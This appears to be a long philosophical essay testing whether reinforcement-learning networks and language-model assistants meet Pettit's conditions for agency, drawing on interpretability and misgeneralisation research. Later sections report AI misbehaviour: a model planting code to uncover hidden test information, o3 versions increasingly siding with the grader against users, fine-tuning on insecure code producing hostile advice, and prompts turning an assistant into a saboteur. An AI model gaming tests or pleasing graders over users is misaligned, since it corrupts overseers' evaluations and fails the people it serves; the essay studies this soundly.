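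With the finished table, the counter reaches the target from any starting square and changes course if someone moves the target halfway through. Yet the table looks a lot like Block's look-up tree, which seemed easy to dismiss.

### A table that nobody wrote

Block's programmers worked out every reply in advance, but nobody worked out the entries in the learned table, so we can't credit its good moves to somebody else. But its entries are just as independent of one another as the replies in Block's tree.

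Suppose training never reached 99 of the 9,900 pairs, so their entries are still random. A random move brings the counter closer with probability 1/4 if the target is in the same row or column, and 1/2 otherwise. Since 1,800 of the pairs share a row or column, the average chance is

(1,800 × 1/4 + 8,100 × 1/2) / 9,900 ≈ 0.45.

The 9,801 correct entries don't improve these odds. Similarly, an engineer who wanted the counter to avoid the target would have to rewrite the whole table. The table only retrieves adjustments that training made one at a time, so it lacks the organisation that Pettit requires and isn't an agent.

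Other accounts disagree. Butlin would count the table as an agent, because reinforcement learning selected its moves for their contribution to reaching the target. Kagan and colleagues warn that judging agency by behaviour alone confuses mimicry with agency, and this warning applies to the table. But they require that a system's activity change its own rules. The table does this while it is learning, but not once an engineer freezes its entries. A simple network with frozen weights doesn't do it either, so their requirement doesn't distinguish a table from a network.

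A very small network can replace the table. Let the counter be in column x and row y, and the target in column X and row Y. The network computes four scores,

right = X − x, left = x − X, up = Y − y, down = y − Y,

and makes the move with the highest score. Since the two squares differ, the highest score is always positive, so the move always brings the counter closer. Sixteen weights, half of them zero, now do the work of 9,900 entries. The network also handles pairs that training missed, and damage to one weight spoils its moves in many situations.

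So the network avoids the objection to Block's tree but faces the objection to the thermostat. One short rule, "close the larger gap", explains everything it does without mentioning a goal. This is partly because the task is so simple. If each of the other 98 squares could be open or blocked, there would be 9,900 × 2⁹⁸ situations, or about 3 × 10³³. Nobody could store a table of that size, and a rule about gaps would leave the counter stuck in the first dead end. Systems trained on harder tasks are better candidates for intentional agency.

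### When the coin moves

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the character generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where a system keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

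A character that isn't pursuing coins will still run into some of them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their network on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a program that only cycled between three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent. The researchers attribute the small difference to the network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the character jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

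We could describe this behaviour as a fixed routine, like the Sphex wasp's, or as the flexible pursuit of a different goal. Checking whether the system still brings about some condition by varied means in the failed runs can help us decide. The wasp doesn't do this, but the CoinRun character reaches the right-hand end of levels it has never encountered, and it times its jumps according to where the monsters and gaps are.

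But the end of the level may not be its goal either. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the character went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. It was apparently heading right, not trying to reach the wall. Moving right is a strange goal in Pettit's sense, because it is never finished. It is also close to a simple rule of pressing right and jumping when something is in the way.

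A level in which the character had to go left for a while to get further right would separate the goal of getting further right from the rule of always moving right. Armstrong and colleagues showed what flexible pursuit of the coin would look like. They used unlabelled images from the new levels to form two hypotheses about the reward, let a person choose between them, and retrained the network on the chosen one. Its score rose to 71.70 per cent, and the retrained character turned back for the coin in the level where the original had stayed at the wall.

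Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau and colleagues' agent-or-device test to policies in a simpler grid. The test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 0.067 to one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The test therefore distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from losing a skill, but nobody applied it to the CoinRun character, so it doesn't settle that case.

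The network may not detect the coin at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a second program to choose when an expert should take over from the CoinRun network. When this program received the game's images, it called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time with a coin in view and never without one. When it received only the network's internal features, it called the expert less often with a coin in view (6.1 per cent) than without (13.4 per cent), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features don't capture the coin. The result is suggestive, but the program did very well by calling the expert at ledges, so it had little need for information about the coin even if the features contained some. Training a probe to find the coin's position from these features would be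 a more direct test.

### Why training leaves the goal open

Training could not correct the CoinRun network, because running to the end of a training level always collected the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the network to learn to find coins anywhere.

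*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why exceptions in training can also fail to help. Suppose a simulated mouse earns at most 1 point per maze for reaching cheese, which is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points on average. If training stops once a policy is within 0.001 of the best possible score, it may stop at this policy, which will fail in nearly every maze if the cheese is later put elsewhere.

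They recommend minimising regret, the gap between the policy's score in a maze and the best score possible there. An adversary chooses the mazes where the gap is largest. The corner-seeking policy has a regret of nearly 1 when the cheese isn't in the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the policy changes. They prove that a policy close enough to the optimum by this standard can't misgeneralise within the mazes the adversary can choose from. Existing training methods only approximate this, and in the experiments misgeneralisation became less common but didn't disappear.

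A mouse in a maze is also a better test of flexibility than the CoinRun character, because reaching the corner often requires moving away from it first. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained with the cheese always near the top-right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances in the maze, including the straight-line distance to the cheese, predicted the choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The straight-line distance mattered even when the path length was the same, although a mouse that wanted only cheese would have no reason to respond to it. The network seems to have two goals, and the straight-line distance to the cheese helps determine which one it pursues.

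Having two goals doesn't disqualify the network, but having a new goal in every situation would. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how orderly such preferences are. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, some with one target object and some with two in succession. Then they gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 new environments, including colours and shapes that it had never met. They assigned each object a score s and assumed that an agent picks A over B with probability

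1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should pick the first over the second 73 per cent of the time and over the third 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the rest, compared with about half for guessing.

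This is good evidence that these networks carry something stable into situations that training never covered, but their goals are still not easy to predict. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

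### Losing at Go

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat it, with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a closed loop of stones and then captures the whole loop. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo the same way.

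Nothing suggests that KataGo has a different goal in these games. The CoinRun character still gets to the right-hand end when it misses the coin, but when KataGo loses, it doesn't get anything else that it reliably seeks. A false representation explains the losses better, so in Pettit's terms the failure is epistemic. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the best Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs easily learn.

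The weakness has also been hard to remove. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but training the attacker further brought its win rate back up to 92 per cent. The second defence was nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender. A new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power still won 81 per cent of games at a moderate search setting. The third, replacing the network with one of a different design, also left the weakness in place. Most of the new attacks were variations on the loop that a human would find no harder to deal with than the original.

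The comparison with the wasp is fair for this kind of position. A person who understood the first trap would recognise the others, while KataGo learned to avoid only particular versions of it. But KataGo adapts its play to an enormous variety of other positions, whereas one small change was enough to make the wasp fail.

Even though somebody built the opponent to exploit KataGo, we would need some reason other than its losses to call these game conditions abnormal. The loops arise through legal moves, and Go players are supposed to look for weaknesses. The better course is to accept that KataGo's pursuit of victory has a gap, and to report its results against ordinary and hostile opponents separately.

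### Minecraft and real homes

It can be hard to tell whether a system misbehaves because of a wrong goal or a false representation. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that plays Minecraft, a game in which players collect wood and other materials to make tools. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, the network's character punched him to death. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but also says that the network mistook the villager for a tree trunk. If so, the network had the intended goal of getting wood, and its representation was false. Alternatively, training may have given it the goal of hitting brown things under leaves. Researchers could look for internal activity that normally accompanies tree trunks and check whether the villager triggers it.

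Physical robots face far more variety than game characters. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its control model π0.5 on two-armed mobile robots in homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms, though they often made mistakes. The layout, furniture and objects all differed from those in training, so the robots' successes are much better evidence of contextual resilience than success in one laboratory kitchen. The model also takes instructions in English, so people can change its task without changing the room.

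The model learned largely by imitating recorded demonstrations. Butlin's argument that supervised learning doesn't produce agents would therefore count against its being an agent, however it behaves in a new home. Pettit would judge it by how well it copes there. Useful tests would include moving a plate while the gripper is reaching for it, blocking the sink, or asking the robot to tidy a room that is already tidy. A robot that had only learned typical movements would do badly in all three.

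### Finding "target on the left" inside a network

Behaviour can't show whether a network has variable realization, so researchers have to look inside. A toy example shows what they look for. Suppose a robot's network has two units with activations h₁ and h₂, and the robot turns left whenever

0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ > 1.

The pairs (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) give 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4. All three pairs encode "target on the left", as do infinitely many other pairs.

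Start at (1, 1) and move 5 units in the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). This takes us to (5, −2). Both activations have changed a lot, but the sum is still 1.4, so the robot still turns left. If we instead move only 1 unit from (1, 1) against the direction (0.6, 0.8), we reach (0.4, 0.2), the sum falls to 0.4, and the robot no longer turns left.

In a real network, researchers first look for activity that varies with some feature, such as the target's position. They then alter that activity and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. The second step is essential because a network can contain information it never uses.

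Mini and colleagues did both with the maze network. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, and eleven of the channels are active where the cheese is. When the researchers set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They also replaced the activity in the eleven channels with activity recorded in other mazes. This changed the network's preferred move at the decisive square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

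These results are consistent with the channels representing where the cheese is, though the 11 per cent suggests that they also carry other information. Editing all eleven channels redirected the mouse slightly better than editing one, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network probably tracks the cheese by other means too. It has several partly independent ways of representing the cheese's location, whereas the thermostat has only its one metal strip to register temperature.

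### Plans for moves not yet made

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play without a built-in model of how the game works. From the network's activity, they could predict for each square whether a box would later leave it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the network first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers changed the plan inside the network, its behavior also changed.

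Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that such a plan can be used to predict the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the character sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute, and that training had encouraged this behaviour.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study, describes how the network forms the plan. It found that particular channels store the future pushes in each direction. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can replace it. Interrupting the memory of the 59 channels that carry paths reduced the number of levels solved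 by 57.6 per cent, against 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. By editing the path channels for boxes and character together, the researchers made the network take a different move of their choosing in 88.1 per cent of cases. They found the same kind of organisation in four other separately trained networks. After they strengthened the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 one.

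Chess networks look ahead too. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network inside the chess program Leela, which can choose a strong move without any search. The researchers copied the network's activity on one square from a slightly altered version of a puzzle into the original. When that square was where the player's following move would land, the copying lowered the log odds of the correct current move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Copying activity on the most influential unrelated square would have reduced it only to about 37 per cent. A simple probe could also predict the player's following move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network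 can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though how far it looks depends strongly on the position.

A network can find a good plan and still not act on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports on 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead worked normally. Most of the winning moves began with a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers reduced that preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

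Leela's network also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose, so the choice conflicted with the network's own assessment. Pettit would call this a practical failure, of a kind people also show, but it is a failure of the network alone. In normal play, Leela combines both outputs in a search, and the search results that the network learned to imitate would put almost all their weight on the winning move. Whether Leela acts on what it represents therefore depends partly on whether we are testing the network or the whole program.

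All these games have fixed rules and small boards, but there are signs of similar organisation in messier settings. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* describes networks that control simulated animals searching for food among predators. The networks showed structured, planning-like behaviour without being given a model of the world or a special memory.

### Is a network just one mechanism?

A critic could point out that the robot in the toy example turns left exactly when 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ exceeds 1, which is a single non-intentional state, much like the bend in a thermostat's strip. As researchers get better at finding such directions, they will more often be able to name one state behind a representation. Anyone who insisted on strict variable realization would then have to treat the discovery of how a network represents something as proof that it doesn't represent it.

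That would be absurd, and Bennett's unity condition shows where the argument goes wrong. The condition turns on whether one mechanical rule covers the whole route from input to behaviour, as it does in a thermostat. In the maze network, a huge range of images activates the cheese channels, and the same activity leads to a step up in one maze and a step left in another, depending on the walls. We can describe the middle of this process briefly in mechanical terms, but we can describe what comes before and after it briefly only by mentioning the cheese and the way to it.

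The critic could briefly describe the Sokoban network's mechanism as "extend paths from boxes and targets, and erase them at walls", and a future researcher might complete that description. But it would still explain how the network pursues its goal, because it describes how the network represents boxes, targets and future moves, and how it finds a way to bring the boxes to the targets. The stored board similarly explains how a programmed chess computer pursues a win. A rival explanation would have to predict the moves without referring to goals or representations. The full list of weights does that, but it is no shorter than the network.

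The argument doesn't apply to every network. The sixteen-weight network on the open grid has a short rule from input to output, and the CoinRun network may be close to having one.

### Verdict on each condition

The Sokoban network is the clearest case of an agent among these systems, and is about as much an agent as Pettit's bottle-righting robot. The maze network also qualifies, with two goals, and so does KataGo, despite a serious blind spot. The CoinRun network is borderline, and the learned table and the sixteen-weight network are not agents. The evidence on the checklist's nine questions is as follows.

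1. **A goal.** The Sokoban, maze and Go systems act to bring about a condition by varied means. Whether they stop when it holds is harder to tell, because games usually end at that point. The permeable wall in CoinRun is a rare exception, and the character kept going.
2. **Representations that guide behaviour.** The maze, Sokoban and chess networks pass, because editing the states changes the moves in the expected way.
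3. **Goals and representations working together.** This is only partly established. Researchers can change what a network registers more cleanly than what it pursues. Subtracting the activity that cheese produces, for example, makes the mouse ignore the cheese, but often has the same effect as hiding it.
4. **Rationality.** The networks meet Pettit's modest standard. Leela's rejected sacrifices are lapses of the kind that he allows in people.
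5. **Normal conditions.** Researchers can specify these before testing, by the rules of a game or the range of its levels.
6. **Systematic failures.** The moved coin, the closed loop of stones and the sacrifice are all identifiable causes that predict new failures, so the systems pass. Passing this test is compatible with failing very often when the cause is present.
7. **Varied situations.** The Sokoban and maze networks pass within their games. KataGo passes against ordinary opponents and fails against some hostile ones. Robots in unfamiliar homes are promising, but success at ordinary chores doesn't show what they would do if their usual method stopped working.
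8. **Variable realization.** The maze network passes, since several channels and probably other circuits carry the cheese's location. On the strict reading, a network that used a single direction for each representation would fail, but so would Pettit's robot if it used one wire.
9. **The system's own organisation.** The table fails because it stores each response separately. The maze and Sokoban networks pass, since the same internal machinery produces suitable moves in levels that they have never met.

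## Language models and the assistants built from them

A Sokoban network moves one player on one board, so it is obvious which system we are testing. This is less obvious for an AI assistant, because the same trained model may be talking to thousands of people at once, following different instructions and sometimes playing different characters, while other software runs the commands it writes. We have to specify which system we mean by "the assistant" before we can ask whether it is an agent.

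### Four candidates and one task

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a program that reads her bank statements and prints what she spent each month. The assistant writes a first version and runs it on sample statements from two banks. The totals for the second bank are wrong because that bank writes the day before the month, so the assistant corrects the code that reads dates. It then tries to install a library it needs for a third bank's files, finds that the computer is offline, and writes the code itself. When all the totals match those the user supplied, it stops and reports that the program is finished.

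The trained weights don't change during this task. They hold a great deal of general information about dates and banks, but they don't record that this bank puts the day first or that the totals have come out right. At the same moment, another user may be running the same weights to delete a very similar program. So the weights alone have neither the goal nor the representations that explain the work. The same is true of the Sokoban network, whose weights push boxes only when a computer runs them on a level.

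One conversation is a better candidate. Philosophers call it a virtual instance, meaning the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whichever computers do the calculating. The request and the wrong totals are both in the text of the conversation, and the model's internal activity depends on them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that the steps of a conversation are also more closely connected than the text suggests. As the model processes each token, components called attention heads store vectors that later steps consult. In the model Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 draws on

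8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000

such links. Some of them seem to carry plans. When researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature standing for "rabbit" was active before Claude had written the first word of the line, and it steered the words that followed.

But without tools, an assistant can only produce text in a conversation. It could propose the first version of the program but not run it, so it would register the wrong totals only if the user ran the program and typed in the results.

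The third candidate is the character the model presents. Keeling and Street (2026) use "characters" for the person-like things that language models can simulate and that at least appear to have stable dispositions. One such character, the helpful assistant, appears in thousands of conversations and is equally patient in all of them, but it has information about this bank's dates in only one. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider a combined candidate, the character within one conversation. This helps in cases where the character changes partway through a conversation. For example, if a malicious prompt turned the helpful assistant into a saboteur halfway through the task, the goal would change within the same conversation.

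Finally, the agent could be the whole system, which includes the model, the tools, the stored files and the program that passes results back to the model. It can run the first version, detect the wrong totals and change the file. It can also outlast a conversation, since notes saved in one conversation can be used in the next.

We can tell the candidates apart if the company running the assistant switches to a different model after the dates are fixed. The new model receives the text but can't use the old model's stored vectors, so it has to build its own. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that two minds have taken part. The philosopher Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we are talking to a virtual entity bound to a conversation thread, which on his view survives the switch. Pettit's conditions favour Chalmers's view here, at least about agency. If the new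 model picks up the goal and the information about dates from the text and finishes the program, the system has gone on pursuing the same goal, much as a company does when it replaces an employee.

We don't have to pick one candidate, since Pettit thinks that a company and the people in it can all be agents. *The Artificial Self* similarly argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) includes the option of identifying a model with its goal, so that any system with the same goal would be the same self. Pettit's conditions apply to each candidate separately, whichever one a model means by "I".

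### The case for agency

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their case on language agents, systems that combine a language model with files that store its observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a short English description of their job, relationships and goals. A program records what the resident observes and uses the language model to identify which memories matter and to write a plan for the day, which can be revised when something unexpected happens. One resident, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in the town, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into the plan.

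Without that goal, the resident's many conversations would have little in common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have beliefs and desires on almost every leading theory, including Stalnaker's and Fodor's. These agents also have a language of thought, which is English. They are most useful for Pettit's purposes because an engineer can change one sentence at a time. If she replaced the party with a book club and left the memories alone, the same information about the neighbours should help the resident start the club. Researchers have found it much harder to change only the goal in game-playing networks.

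A sentence in a file isn't a desire merely because it describes one. If the language model didn't use the file, the resident would be like the home computer that stores a floor plan and never uses it. The party is good evidence that the model did use the file.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more doubtful about a language model on its own, because it isn't clear that its desires are stable enough. They also suggest that a system has no beliefs or desires if everything it does is explained partly by somebody else's thoughts about that behaviour, as with a puppet. The assistant with the bank statements passes this test, because the user never thought about how to read the dates. It would fail if she dictated every edit. But Pettit can't accept the test as it stands, because it would exclude all of his group agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use it to deny that Microsoft has beliefs, since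 an employee has thoughts about each thing Microsoft does.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. Their argument starts from an everyday observation:

1. ChatGPT answers questions, often correctly.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs.
3. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
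4. Anything that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.
5. So ChatGPT has beliefs and goals.

A good reply to the objection that ChatGPT is just autocomplete is that this description could be true but incomplete. A van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is just that. Bizarre mistakes don't show that a system has no mind either, since children make plenty of them.

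The first step is the weak point. Block's look-up tree also answers questions in the ordinary sense, so the remaining steps would imply that it has beliefs and goals. If "answers" means something that the tree doesn't do, we need to know how ChatGPT is organised before we can accept the premise. Like Pettit, Cappelen and Dever note that we recognise minds in other people without looking inside them, but when we do so, we already assume that their behaviour doesn't come from a look-up tree.

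Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that ChatGPT has the goal of answering the question, not that it would keep pursuing any goal by other means after a setback. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* is more cautious, and finds better evidence that language models have internal representations than that they have stable dispositions to act.

### Playing a part

On the role-play view, a language model has no goals of its own. It has learned from human writing how all sorts of characters talk, and it continues each conversation as a suitable character would. When the assistant writes "I want to get these totals right", nobody wants anything, just as nobody wants to kill Duncan when an actor plays Macbeth.

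The comparison with an actor is less convincing when the system has tools. An actor playing a cook can use an empty pan, but if he has to serve the audience dinner, he must find the salt and notice when the meat is done. Similarly, a model can't play a competent programmer working with real bank statements unless something in it registers the date format and adjusts the next edit to match. The role may explain where the system's goal came from, which doesn't matter for Pettit's conditions, but not how the system achieves it.

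The role-play view raises a problem about stability, because a goal that belongs to a role may disappear when the role ends. Beckmann and Butlin describe evidence that some characters are more durable than the original view suggested. Lu and colleagues prompted three models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. In one model, only four directions in this activity accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. In all three, the main direction ran from typical assistant roles, such as librarian, to fantastical ones. The helpful assistant therefore seems to occupy a definite region of the model's internal activity.

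But training can also move a model out of that region by accident. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to express hostility to humans and give harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Beckmann and Butlin attribute this to the training shifting the model towards a malicious character that it could already play.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise a different difficulty: we can infer what a system believes from its actions only if we know what it wants, and vice versa, as with the robot in the corridor. Animals' desires are usually easy to guess, but we know much less about what a language model wants, if anything, and its beliefs change easily with the prompt. We therefore can't rely on either to work out the other. In an ordinary chat, the model's only actions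 are its statements, so we can't check what it says against what it does.

One of Smith and colleagues' examples comes from a test of honesty in which the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a possible security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure. But it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so it probably wasn't trying to fool anyone. When the researchers told Gemini it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity, it almost always stopped playing the agent.

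They got a very different result when the prompt simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini was then very difficult to persuade otherwise, which was not the case when the prompt told it to pretend to be Qwen. Telling Gemini to pretend seems to have given it a part to play, while telling it that it was Qwen seems to have changed what it believed.

These examples show that a single statement is poor evidence of what a model believes or wants. They don't show that the model has no beliefs or desires, and Smith and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They suggest that systems with tools may be easier to interpret because their actions can contradict their words. If an assistant reports that the totals are correct but keeps editing the code that adds them up, we have a reason to doubt the report.

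### Are a model's beliefs consistent?

If a model has beliefs, the same belief should guide many different responses. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf who might secretly be the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked the model three questions about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They then tried to predict some of the answers from a single number per case, which they inferred from the other answers and interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

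Most of the decisions came in three forms that ought to lead to the same choice. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill. A bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise has an expected value of

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1,

which is positive when p is above 0.2. A model should therefore make the same choice if the prompt offers this bet, tells it to act whenever the probability is above 20 per cent, or makes missing an illness four times as costly as a false alarm.

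For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions based on two of the three forms also worked well for the third. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability if the decision was a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

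Smolin and Wilder also cite less favourable studies. Pal and colleagues (2025) argued that models' stated confidence doesn't match their actions, and Chen and colleagues (2026) argued that models' probabilities don't always fit together as probability theory requires. These findings needn't conflict with Smolin and Wilder's, because people's beliefs guide their decisions without obeying probability theory exactly, and Pettit requires only modest rationality.

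The results are good evidence that strong models act on fairly consistent beliefs, at least in short decisions with two options. They are weaker evidence about whether those beliefs are true, because a model that exaggerated every patient's risk would pass as long as it did so consistently. The best models' statements seem to reflect what guides their decisions. A single stated probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together.

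These beliefs belong to a model in a particular conversation, not to its weights alone. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers depended on which passage the model had written. A model can therefore reach different beliefs in two conversations, even with the same weights and evidence.

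What a model represents as true can also depend on the character it is playing. Beckmann and Butlin report that Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates claims the model represents as true from those it represents as false. The model may represent the same claim as true when playing one character and false when playing another. A probe that seems to show what the model believes may therefore show only what its current character believes.

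### Preferences and long tasks

Smolin and Wilder told the models what counted as a good decision, so their results show how consistently a model pursues an assigned goal, not what it would prefer if it could choose. Rewording a bet can change a weak model's decision, which is evidence against its having a stable goal in that task, though Smolin and Wilder point out that avoiding bets could also be a sign of risk aversion. Rewording affects the strongest models' decisions less, which better supports their having a stable goal.

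A change of character can have a much larger effect than a change of wording. Beckmann and Butlin report that Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much it prefers a task. In the default assistant, activity along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. In a malicious character, it was strong for phishing. The preferences seem orderly within each character, but they can reverse between characters. This makes it hard to attribute a single set of preferences to the weights across all their conversations, but it doesn't rule out a stable goal within one conversation.

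A system could make consistent short decisions and still lose track of its goal in a long task. The software around a language model can help with this, as it does in Voyager, an agent built on GPT-4 to play Minecraft. Voyager was told to discover and accomplish as many different things as possible. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe how it saved the instructions for each item it learned to make and reused them to make harder ones, eventually reaching diamond equipment. Because Voyager relied on this library of skills as well as GPT-4's plans to build on its earlier progress, we should attribute the long pursuit to Voyager as a whole and not to GPT-4.

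Voyager's success shows that it could build on what it had learned, but we can learn more about a system's goal from how it deals with an obstacle. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR scored a task with hidden tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. Finding this indirect way round an obstacle is better evidence that the model was pursuing a goal than ordinary success, which might come from following a familiar routine. The goal may, however, have been a high score rather than a good solution.

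### Changing beliefs to find a goal

A model whose goal is to help its users and a model whose goal is a high score behave alike whenever helping users earns a high score. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated these goals by changing a model's beliefs about the grader, the program that scores its answers during training.

Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models behaved, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and recorded which quotation marks they used.

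A simple model of the choice, which is not theirs, shows why they had to change both beliefs. Let h be the model's existing habit of using double quotation marks, g the strength of its tendency to please the grader, and u the strength of its tendency to please users. Suppose that the log odds of its using double quotation marks are

h + g − u, if it believes that the grader wants them and users don't, and
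h − g + u, if it believes the reverse.

The difference is 2(g − u). The habit cancels out, and a positive result means that the model favours the grader.

If the documents mentioned only the grader's preference, a model that cared only about users might infer that users shared it, and would then appear to be pleasing the grader. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

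They checked the full method on three models trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four comparisons between the two. They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

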